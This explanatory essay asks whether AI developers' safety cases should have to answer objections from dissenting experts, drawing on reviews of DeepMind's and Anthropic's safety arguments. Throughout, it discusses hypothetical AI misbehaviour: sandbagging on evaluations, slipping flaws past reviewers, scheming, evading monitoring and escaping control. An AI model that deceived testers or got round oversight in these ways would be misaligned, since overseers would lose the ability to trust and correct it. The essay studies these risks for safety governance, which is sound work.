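# Should AI safety cases be required to answer the strongest objections of dissenting experts?

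## What a safety case is and what it would mean to answer objections

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators have written them since the 1960s. More recently, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer normally writes the argument and usually wants to go ahead with the system. One proposed remedy for this conflict of interest is a duty to answer, under which the developer must respond in writing to specified objections from experts who think the argument fails, before anyone decides whether to go ahead. Whether this would be worth the effort depends largely on what "answer" means, and people use the word in several ways.

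### The parts of a safety case

Industries adopted safety cases after major accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The thinking was that a regulator should set the safety goal and leave the means to the people who build and run the system, because they know it best and detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-moving industry.

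*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims leading up to the top claim that the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest claims in the hierarchy. The scope states which version of the model the case covers, who can use it, with what safeguards, and for how long. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they show that the system is safe.

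A safety case supports a decision, typically whether to build, release or license something. The developer produces the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have mostly reduced safety cases to a justification at the point of release, whereas older industries start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. If the written argument begins only at release, an expert who thinks a company trained its model badly has little in it to challenge.

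### Three ways to object

Google DeepMind published an AI safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The version below roughly follows its structure but uses invented test results. In it, the company is deciding whether to let its staff use a new model in their daily work.

- Top claim: the model cannot cause severe harm in internal use.
  - Supporting claim A: the model cannot hide harmful actions from the people who check its work. Test result: the testers told it to slip a flaw past a code reviewer 50 times, and the reviewer caught all 50.
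  - Supporting claim B: the model does not understand its own situation well enough to plan around those checks. Test result: it solved 1 of 20 puzzles that required it to work out how the company was monitoring it.

The developer also assumes that severe harm would require both abilities, so lacking either one is enough to rule it out. If a critic refutes claim A, claim B can therefore still support the top claim, but the argument has no similar backup for the assumption itself.

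In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt any part of a safety case. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) holds that there are only three types, and illustrates them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety might be a bat, in which case the evidence is wrong (an undermining defeater). Tweety might be a bird too young to fly, in which case the evidence is right but the conclusion doesn't follow (an undercutting defeater). Or Tweety might be a penguin, a counterexample to the claim itself (a rebutting defeater).

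An undermining objection to the small case would be that the company tested an earlier version of the model than the one its staff will get. The 50 caught attempts would then be evidence about a different model. The company could fix this with fairly little effort by rerunning the tests on the newer version.

An undercutting objection accepts the test results but disputes whether they support the developer's claim. For example, the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may have withheld tools that it will have in daily use. Repeating the same test would not answer such an objection, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence or a more modest claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raised this kind of objection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They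 judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

A rebutting objection can dispute a claim without disputing the tests. Suppose staff let the model push updates to a live service. One bad update that passes the ordinary checks could do severe harm without the model hiding anything. Barrett and colleagues found historical examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike losses are above it,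 at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Neither incident shows that a model would push such an update, but they cast doubt on the assumption that severe harm takes unusual stealth, and both supporting claims depend on that assumption. To answer the objection, the developer would probably have to remove the model's permission to push updates or withdraw the top claim.

A critic can also build objections into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision. Barrett and colleagues wrote three, which argued against relying on tests of the model's behaviour, against relying on human oversight, and against testing the product without also examining the organisation that makes it. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.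 The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. This makes it hard to judge which objections are material, because an objection is material only if it would change the decision if it were correct, and nobody outside DeepMind could say what the decision was.

A developer can answer an objection by fixing the problem, showing that the critic is mistaken, narrowing the claim, or knowingly accepting the doubt and giving reasons. A doubt accepted in this way is called a residual doubt. Goodenough and colleagues concede that anyone can go on raising doubts forever, and that at some point people decide they have dealt with enough of them. DeepMind had listed several defeaters to its own case, but Barrett and colleagues objected that it neither estimated how much risk these left nor explained why that risk was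 acceptable.

### Four strengths of duty

The weakest duty a company could have toward the undermining objection, that it tested the wrong version, is to publish the objection next to the safety case. Readers then judge it for themselves, and the staff get their model on schedule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has come close to doing this. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, and the nearest thing to a safety case that AI companies now issue regularly. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any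 part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a duty to publish would have removed that choice.

Under a duty to respond, the company must also reply in writing about the version it tested. It might rerun the tests, or it might only write that the two versions are nearly the same, since the company still decides whether its own answer is good enough.

The next stronger duty is to satisfy an independent judge outside the company, who decides whether the reply meets the objection. "Nearly the same" may no longer be enough. Even so, the judge might rule weeks after staff have started using the model, and an adverse ruling would then lead to a penalty or bad publicity. Only the strongest duty, to delay the decision until the judge is satisfied, keeps the model out of use in the meantime, and it also gives the judge something close to a veto.

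A company can write any of the four into its own policy, but it can also remove them later. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for outside reviewers to state publicly where they disagree with a risk report, but contains no commitment to reply to them. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further than its commitments, suggesting that third parties should ideally determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate, which amounts to an independent judge.

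An industry agreement would spread the burden, so that no company loses time to a rival by answering its critics. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A later agreement could add a duty to respond to what those evaluators write, though the signatories would have to police one another. A regulator with the right powers could impose all four duties and also act as the judge. Courts would usually come in last, because they enforce duties that a statute or contract has already created. They can also send a decision back to a regulator that ignored a serious objection.

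### Whose objection

A dissenting expert's objection is an argument, from someone who knows the field, that a particular step in the case fails. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains a good example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether that objection is material depends on what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold.

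A test finding becomes an objection only when somebody connects it to a claim. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. That finding would become an objection if, for instance, somebody pointed out that the developer's argument depends on such a limit.

Anyone can submit a public comment, and many comments concern values or local interests more than errors of reasoning. US agencies that make rules must generally invite comments and respond to the significant ones, which provides a model for answering large numbers of comments. An employee's warning often concerns a fact that outsiders cannot see, and it calls for investigation and protection from retaliation more than debate. Anthropic's policy promises both to staff who report that the company has broken the policy, and the company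 must also document its findings. On paper, an employee who reports a breach can therefore expect more of a response than an outside expert who disputes the reasoning.

Precedents from other fields mix all of these. In licensing, US nuclear regulators hear from states and local residents as well as engineers. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees consist mainly of invited experts, and military red teams are appointed to criticize. A rule that worked for one of these groups may not work for dissenting AI researchers.

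### Where the two sides part

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks outside criticism is useless, but people disagree first about whether companies should be forced to engage with it. Anthropic already invites reviewers, and in October 2026 it began giving a METR team access like an employee's, which suggests that companies may do much of this voluntarily. But GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the company's risk reports valuable for transparency while noting that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher and argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

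It is unclear whether a right to object would improve safety or only add delay. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on one round of review of one safety case, and Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reviewers found real gaps in the argument, but that doesn't show that their review would prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that robust evidence is lacking even for safety cases themselves, so firm numbers on the benefit of adding objections are unlikely.

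People also disagree about whether advice makes any difference when the recipient can overrule it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Publishing a disagreement may or may not put enough public pressure on them to take it seriously.

People also dispute whether appointed critics do as well as critics who believe their own objections. To counter the developer's bias, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is closer to assigned dissent (arguing a role) than to authentic dissent (arguing what one believes). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, accepts a red team's failure to break a safety measure as evidence if there is good reason to think the team is capable and well motivated. Whether critics can be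 motivated by an assignment is an empirical question, and the defence sector has the longest experience with assigned critics.

Someone must decide which objections a safety case has to answer, because people can always raise more doubts. A company may choose the easy ones if it decides for itself, but critics could overwhelm it with paperwork if they can demand an answer to any objection they like.

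Finally, someone has to judge whether the replies answer the objections. AISI observed in 2024 that researchers disagreed strongly about how likely severe risks were and which safety methods worked, so a judge who knows the subject will often have already taken a side. A judge who doesn't know it may accept whatever reads well. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could drift into it. The danger has grown because AI can now generate safety documents that seem coherent with no human understanding behind them, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). A company could produce its replies to objections in the same way.

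## The case for requiring an answer

The case for a duty to answer draws on the work of people who mostly wanted something slightly different. Safety engineers worried that people who write safety cases find what they set out to find, and AI researchers worried that regulators would hear only from the developer. Their work also provides material for two other arguments: that developers hold evidence nobody else can see, and that a written answer gives people something to check later. Some of these arguments support little more than publishing the objections, while others make sense only if somebody outside the company judges the reply.

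### People find what they look for

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people thought safety cases would solve the industry's problems. She was not persuaded, and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

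Leveson explains the reasoning in her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. People concentrate on evidence that confirms their goal, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A safety case author's goal is to show that the system is safe. Some evidence of safety is always available, whether or not the system is safe, so the finished case can look persuasive either way. Leveson (2014) added in a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Having a second person review the same argument therefore gives little protection against the bias.

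The invented safety case for staff use of a new model shows how this can go wrong. A code reviewer caught all 50 of the model's attempts to slip a flaw through, and the company concluded that the model cannot hide harmful actions. Suppose a reader starts out giving that claim an even chance, and thinks a model without the ability would get caught all 50 times with 95% probability. The reader's confidence should then depend on how likely a model *with* the ability would be to get caught all 50 times. If that probability is 5%, the reader should be 95% confident in the company's claim. If it is 80%, because such a model would usually recognise the test and fail on purpose, the reader should be only 54% confident. An author looking for support has no particular reason to estimate that probability.

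Overlooking a single doubt of this kind can make a safety case seem much stronger than it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. If a neglected objection lowered confidence in just one part to 90%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86%. Confidence would fall less in an argument with several independent lines of support.

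It is harder to say how common the bias is in practice. Leveson, relying largely on her own reading, considers most of the published safety cases she has seen incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is difficult, if not impossible, for an author to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but find this one credible. But a contributor to the mailing list where Leveson posted, writing in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety-case regimes, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. Like Leveson's view of the published cases, this is largely one person's impression.

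Leveson prefers detailed rules based on historical precedent, and would not certify a system on the basis of a safety argument at all, even one that answered objections. Frontier AI has little precedent for such rules. Her slides also describe an approach that would transfer more easily to AI, a "non-advocate" assessment of how a new US missile defence system might launch by accident. The assessors looked for ways the system could fail, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as its designers intended, so checking the components individually would not have revealed the danger. The assessors also used Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, so it is unclear how much of their success came from setting out to find failures.

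The engineer Matthew Squair went further in the same discussion. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he said he would trust safety cases more if they had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if the case itself argued that the system was unsafe. Compulsory criticism of this kind is close to a duty to answer, but Squair did not say how the developer would have to respond.

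If Leveson is right about bias, a duty merely to respond is an odd remedy, because the reply comes from the people whose judgement is in doubt. A developer who overlooked the possibility of deliberate failure will probably find reasons to dismiss it when a critic raises it. Publishing the objection at least shows readers the possibility the developer missed, and an independent judge can decide whether the dismissal holds. Even without a judge, a reply is still useful, because the developer would have to estimate how often a capable model would have failed all 50 attempts, and readers could dispute the number.

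Some safety engineers already expect authors to answer objections to their safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the developer builds a positive case, then builds a negative case made up of defeaters, tries to resolve them, and judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The aim is confidence that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision", which is close to the definition of a material objection. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls vigorous and sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend bringing in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. A duty to answer would compel developers to address objections and give outsiders the right to add doubts to the developer's list.

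### What only the developer knows

Many objections depend on facts that the critic cannot find out. For instance, a critic may suspect that the testers withheld tools the model will have in daily use, but only the company can say which tools the model had during testing. If the company does not say, outsiders cannot tell whether the objection is trivial or fatal.

A duty to answer also depends on the premise that leaving an objection unanswered should count against the developer. This premise is already part of safety cases, which place the burden of proof on the developer. They also let a company choose its own methods because it knows its system best, so it has little basis for refusing questions about that system.

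Leveson pointed out that most details of aircraft design are proprietary, so neither the public nor independent evaluators could check a safety case that depended on them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a similar problem. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind could have answered both questions in a paragraph.

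Another gap would have taken more work to fill. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and it described the support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short analogy with human employees. If DeepMind had been required to respond, it would have had to produce the analysis or admit that it had none.

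This argument supports a duty to respond more directly than the other three. Publishing the objection doesn't help readers who are missing the same facts as the critic. An independent judge has the same problem unless the judge can see the evidence or make the company supply it. But the company's reply comes from an interested party, so somebody may have to check it. If the reply concerns security measures or trade secrets, the person checking it would probably have to work in confidence.

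Giving reviewers access to the evidence could partly replace a duty to respond, and the DeepMind reviewers lean towards this. They recommend that outside reviewers receive a description of the system and its surroundings, along with the company's analyses of hazards and risks. Access lets reviewers find problems they would not have known to ask about. But a written reply commits the company to a position and explains why it thinks the critic is wrong, which handing over documents does not do.

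*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also names conflicted incentives, alongside confirmation bias, as a reason for outside review. A company that has honestly overlooked something may change its mind once a critic points it out, but one that wants to release its model this month has a motive to dismiss the same objection even after understanding it. Incentives are therefore a better argument for an independent judge than bias is. The reviewers do not go that far. They describe outside scrutiny as essential if safety cases are to work as "accountability instruments", and they want all frontier developers to publish their cases, but they propose no rule that a developer must answer the criticism.

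### A record that later events can test

A written answer also commits the company to reasons that people can later compare with what happened. Suppose a critic objects that the model can tell when it is being tested. The company replies that the model mentioned being tested in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its reasoning records, and that it would reconsider if the rate rose above 1 in 100. Six months later the rate is 1 in 20. Anyone who compares the reply with the new rate can see that the company's reason for dismissing the objection no longer holds. Without the reply, the company could say that it had never relied on the low rate.

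This works only if the answer is specific enough to turn out wrong and someone later checks it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that auditors keep monitoring a system after its release and revoke its certification if new evidence invalidates the original case. Auditors could do this more easily if the developer had said in advance what evidence would invalidate the case. The DeepMind reviewers ask DeepMind to do this, partly because its safety case relies on the absence of some abilities that it is working to improve.

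A company's past answers could also help people judge how far to trust its next one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If it is sunny on 19 out of 20 days for which the forecaster predicted sun, people can have 95% confidence in the next such forecast. Similarly, a company's latest answer would deserve more trust if its earlier ones had mostly proved correct. AI companies now issue risk reports every few months, so they could build a track record fairly quickly on narrow questions, such as what the next model will be able to do.

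It would provide much less evidence about catastrophe. Writing about safety cases in general, the former British offshore safety regulator Peter Wilkinson notes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that major accidents are rare and that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. A company could give its critics bad answers and still go years without a disaster.

If the purpose is to keep a record, the company has to reply, but nobody has to judge the reply at the time. If the company only published the objection, people would later know that somebody had warned it, but not why it went ahead anyway. The release doesn't have to wait for the reply, because one that came two weeks late would serve nearly as well, provided it came before the events that tested it. But a company that expects people to hold its words against it will tend to write vague replies that can never turn out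 to be false, such as "We take this concern seriously and continue to monitor it." A judge with the power to send back such replies would make the record more useful.

### A decision-maker who hears one side

In the usual procedure, the evaluator reads only the developer's argument. Clymer and colleagues, following Leveson, worry that safety arguments often leave out important considerations or ways harm could happen, and that evaluators may not notice. Omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the document may be true.

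Clymer and colleagues propose reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". A competent group of outside experts could write the risk case. Ideally, they add, there would be "multiple back-and-forths" and in-person deliberation like that of the FDA's advisory committees. They like that those committees consist of outside experts, are often open to the public, keep a public record of discussions that don't involve sensitive intellectual property, and vote formally. The evaluator, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, would then decide based on both cases. Regulators could pay for red teams so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

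Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a full requirement. Critics get a hearing before the decision, and someone other than the developer makes it. But it doesn't require the developer to reply to each serious objection, or the evaluator to explain why an objection failed. The back-and-forth would only "ideally" happen. A developer could take part throughout, answer most objections at length and still leave a serious one unanswered.

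The reasoning behind the proposal seems to justify such a rule, because a risk case without a reply is one-sided too. Critics make mistakes and often work without the company's data. An evaluator who reads that the model probably recognised its tests, but never sees the company's logs, might keep a safe model off the market. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a procedure in which they answer.

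Whether the evaluator has to be independent depends on why the decision-maker is poorly informed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that the executives who decide on a release may have a limited technical background. They could learn as much from a risk case and a reply as a regulator could. If they already understand the objection but prefer to go ahead, more information will not help, and the reason for having an outside judge is again their incentives.

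Feakins and colleagues object to the proposal itself, because the original idea was for risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and because industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected it. Their first point is correct. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, recalls that his review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". That would have changed the name and emphasis of the existing document, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a second document written by different people. The Ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against their version. However, Clymer and colleagues describe it in only a few paragraphs and leave most of the procedure open.

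### What older industries expect

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this comparison doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries rely on. Their example is a published template for AI and cyberattacks. In it, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

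Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start only at release also affects when a duty to answer should begin. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by tests, such as what happens when birds strike an engine, but also by the design decisions they made and justified over years of development. If AI companies followed this practice, experts could object to a design while the company could still choose another. They might object, for example, to a planned type of model that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read. By the time of release, the company has already paid for the training and has a finished product to sell. Feakins and colleagues don't propose such a duty, but they ask for closer collaboration between AI researchers and safety engineers.

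Older industries also have regulators who question the safety case. Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes so strongly emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator. He helped develop both regimes, so he is hardly neutral. But if he is right, a company that adopts the safety case without the regulator leaves out the part that deals with bias. This supports requiring companies to satisfy an independent judge more than it supports giving dissenting experts a right to replies, since a regulator with capable staff can raise many of the objections itself.

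Leveson doubts that regulators can do this well. She describes a European regulator who told her that regulators in his industry accepted applicants' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for them to understand. When she asked how they could know whether the results were even reasonable without understanding the designs, he had no answer.

Dissenting experts might be most useful to a regulator in that position, because following a dispute about one step of an argument is easier than reconstructing the whole design, and a good objection shows the regulator where to look. The regulator still needs staff who can tell a sound reply from a merely fluent one. Wilkinson suspects that part of the difference between countries comes from regulators' status and salaries, which seem to have been somewhat higher in Britain and Australia than in the United States, at least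 in the past.

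## The case against a requirement, and what its critics prefer

If a regulator can't tell a sound reply from a fluent one, a duty to answer will favour the company with the best writers. Critics of a requirement also worry about delay, false balance, secrecy and the influence of lawyers. Careful drafting of the requirement could deal with much of this. It would help less with the deeper objection that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for very capable models, so answering critics would only make a failed argument look better. Most of these critics still want outside scrutiny, but organised differently.

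### Rewarding good arguers

Suppose a critic says that the model in the invented safety case recognised its tests and failed them on purpose. The company could build more realistic tests, which might take two months and produce unwelcome results. Or two employees could spend a week writing ten pages on why deliberate failure is unlikely. If either would satisfy the rule, most companies will write the ten pages, which makes the document look better without making the model any safer.

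Critics also can't match the company's effort. An evaluator quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and already struggling to read and respond to all of developers' safety claims. Every reply to an objection would give them more to review.

The best answer to this is that a rule can specify what counts as a reply. For an objection about deliberate failure, it could require a new test result, a change to the model's permissions, or a numerical estimate that later events could contradict. Among the improvements that the DeepMind reviewers said their review might lead to, more realistic evaluations would change what DeepMind knows about its model, while tighter wording would change only the document. Without a requirement, the safety case would still be a piece of advocacy by equally skilled company writers, with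 nobody arguing against them.

### Delay

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a single three-month round of review and leaves open how many rounds a full exchange would need. If a company had to wait for two such rounds, a model that was ready in January would come out in July. Rivals would gain from the delay and could pay sympathetic experts to object. People who want to stop AI development would have a reason to file as many objections as they could.

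Delay might even make the world less safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that if one developer slows down alone, less responsible ones may take the lead. This argument is convenient for AI companies, but some outsiders accept it too. In many circumstances, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would not want a company that was notably more responsible than its rivals to pause, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the risks those rivals create.

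However, a company that only has to reply can do so on its own schedule. Only a duty to satisfy a judge first can delay a release, and even then a regulator could set deadlines and ask for objections early. The DeepMind reviewers thought closer contact with the company could have saved them time. They could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing analyses instead of producing their own. A rule for all developers would also slow a company's rivals, at least those in the same jurisdiction. US nuclear licensing offers some evidence on how much delay objectors cause.

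### Weak and strong objections side by side

A company required to answer ten objections might give good answers to nine weak ones and a poor answer to the one that is fatal to its safety case. A busy executive may then conclude that the company dealt with 90% of the criticism. Ten weak objections can also make a sound safety case look controversial.

Limiting the list to material objections would still admit many far-fetched ones, such as "The model has already copied itself to a foreign server", because they too would change the decision if they were correct. The rule would therefore also have to require some supporting evidence, and for AI it is unusually hard to say how much. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human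 control. A strict evidence requirement could therefore exclude the most important objection.

Another option is to screen the people who raise objections. Greenblatt suggests how in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, where he discusses which outside groups should get to review a company's mostly unredacted risk report. A group might have to put down a large deposit, collect signatures or be appointed by a government. It would also need to be free of financial ties to AI companies and able to keep secrets. The ban on financial ties would make it harder for rivals to cause delay through hired experts. Deposits would be less useful, because a lobby group can afford one more easily than an academic with a good objection can.

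### Secrets

Some honest answers to critics would be dangerous to publish. If a critic doubts that a filter stops the model from helping people make a pathogen, the most informative reply might describe the requests that still get through. Anthropic gives this as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. The other is that some information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

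The two reasons can overlap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Someone who fears fast AI progress might well agree with that decision, whatever they think of Anthropic's commercial interests. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a dissenting expert would be most useful in such cases.

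The DeepMind reviewers recommend controlled disclosure, in which the developer states that further evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and, where possible, shows it to trusted reviewers. Greenblatt would also have the developer publish a redaction policy and have outsiders comment on whether the redactions hide key evidence about risk. This could work well for an independent judge, but it does less for the critic who raised the objection, who may learn only that someone else has seen the answer and found it adequate.

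### What the lawyers will allow

Plaintiffs can use a company's written reply against it in a lawsuit. Suppose the company's engineers think the critic is partly right, and that deliberate failure might explain a fifth of the caught attempts. A regulator would want to know that, but because a plaintiff's lawyer would too, the legal department will prefer a sentence such as "Our evaluations are consistent with industry best practice."

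Burdensome consequences can discourage admissions even when no court is involved. GovAI reports Anthropic's view that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because it would then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". Both statements come from people explaining why a company loosened its own rules, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

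Companies might also publish less. The DeepMind reviewers worried that even their own criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Requiring developers to answer objections only to published cases would discourage them further, so they would also have to be required to publish.

An independent judge could refuse to accept "industry best practice" as an answer. But if admitting a problem means a delayed release or a lost lawsuit, the company may respond by evading more carefully. Defensive writing is probably the hardest of the practical objections to a requirement to meet, because the penalties that make a company take critics seriously also discourage it from admitting problems.

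### When no safety case would be good enough

Greenblatt's deeper objection is that companies may not be able to make a "high-assurance" safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a case might mean showing that a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, stays below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. Writing when Anthropic's October 2024 policy was current, he put companies' chance of succeeding at less than 20% if they built such AI within four years.

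One obstacle is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the best hackers of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this in four years. Another is scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing goals of its own. Even if all the evidence on scheming were favourable, which he considered about 15% likely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to only about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model might provide it, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not get a tenfold reduction from them and stay competitive. Earlier AI systems could do some of the safety research. On optimistic assumptions he counted this as six extra years of work, but five of those years would come from systems that needed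 high-assurance safety cases themselves.

He also expected companies to go ahead without such a case. So far he has been partly right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that in its 2026 rewrite Anthropic dropped a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, citing competition. But Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Greenblatt had allowed for short delays like these, but not for long ones.

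Greenblatt's numbers are one person's judgement, and 0.25% is a demanding standard. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the proposal to put AI systems "on trial", is more optimistic. He thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe if they had a couple of years for careful research. But 90% confidence leaves a 10% chance of being wrong, forty times Greenblatt's limit. The argument will get stronger as models improve. It is weaker for today's models because a developer can still try to show that a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe.

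If Greenblatt is right, requiring companies to answer dissenting experts could do harm. A company would file a case that cannot succeed and reply at length to each critic's objections, and readers might take the exchange as a sign of rigour. Greenblatt expects that emphasising safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. He also thinks that arguing for safety puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind and makes employees less likely to look for evidence of danger.

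Feakins and colleagues reply that he is really criticising how AI researchers have used safety cases, since anyone preparing a proper one would gather evidence about risks throughout development. This reasonably answers the point about researchers' frame of mind, but even researchers with good habits can't gather evidence about scheming that nobody knows how to collect.

Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that compile the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, interviews with staff and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. He takes seriously the worry that this would lift the burden of proof from developers, since a lack of compelling evidence of danger could sound like permission to continue, even when a company can't show that its model is safe. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, and suggests that they say when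 they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

Under Greenblatt's proposal, outsiders without conflicts of interest would comment on the company's risk report, and the company could respond before publication. The report might include a safety case for them to criticise. A duty to answer would require the company to respond. If it had no good answer about scheming, a judge could make it say so on the record. His argument is therefore a strong one against treating a completed set of replies as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against requiring the replies.

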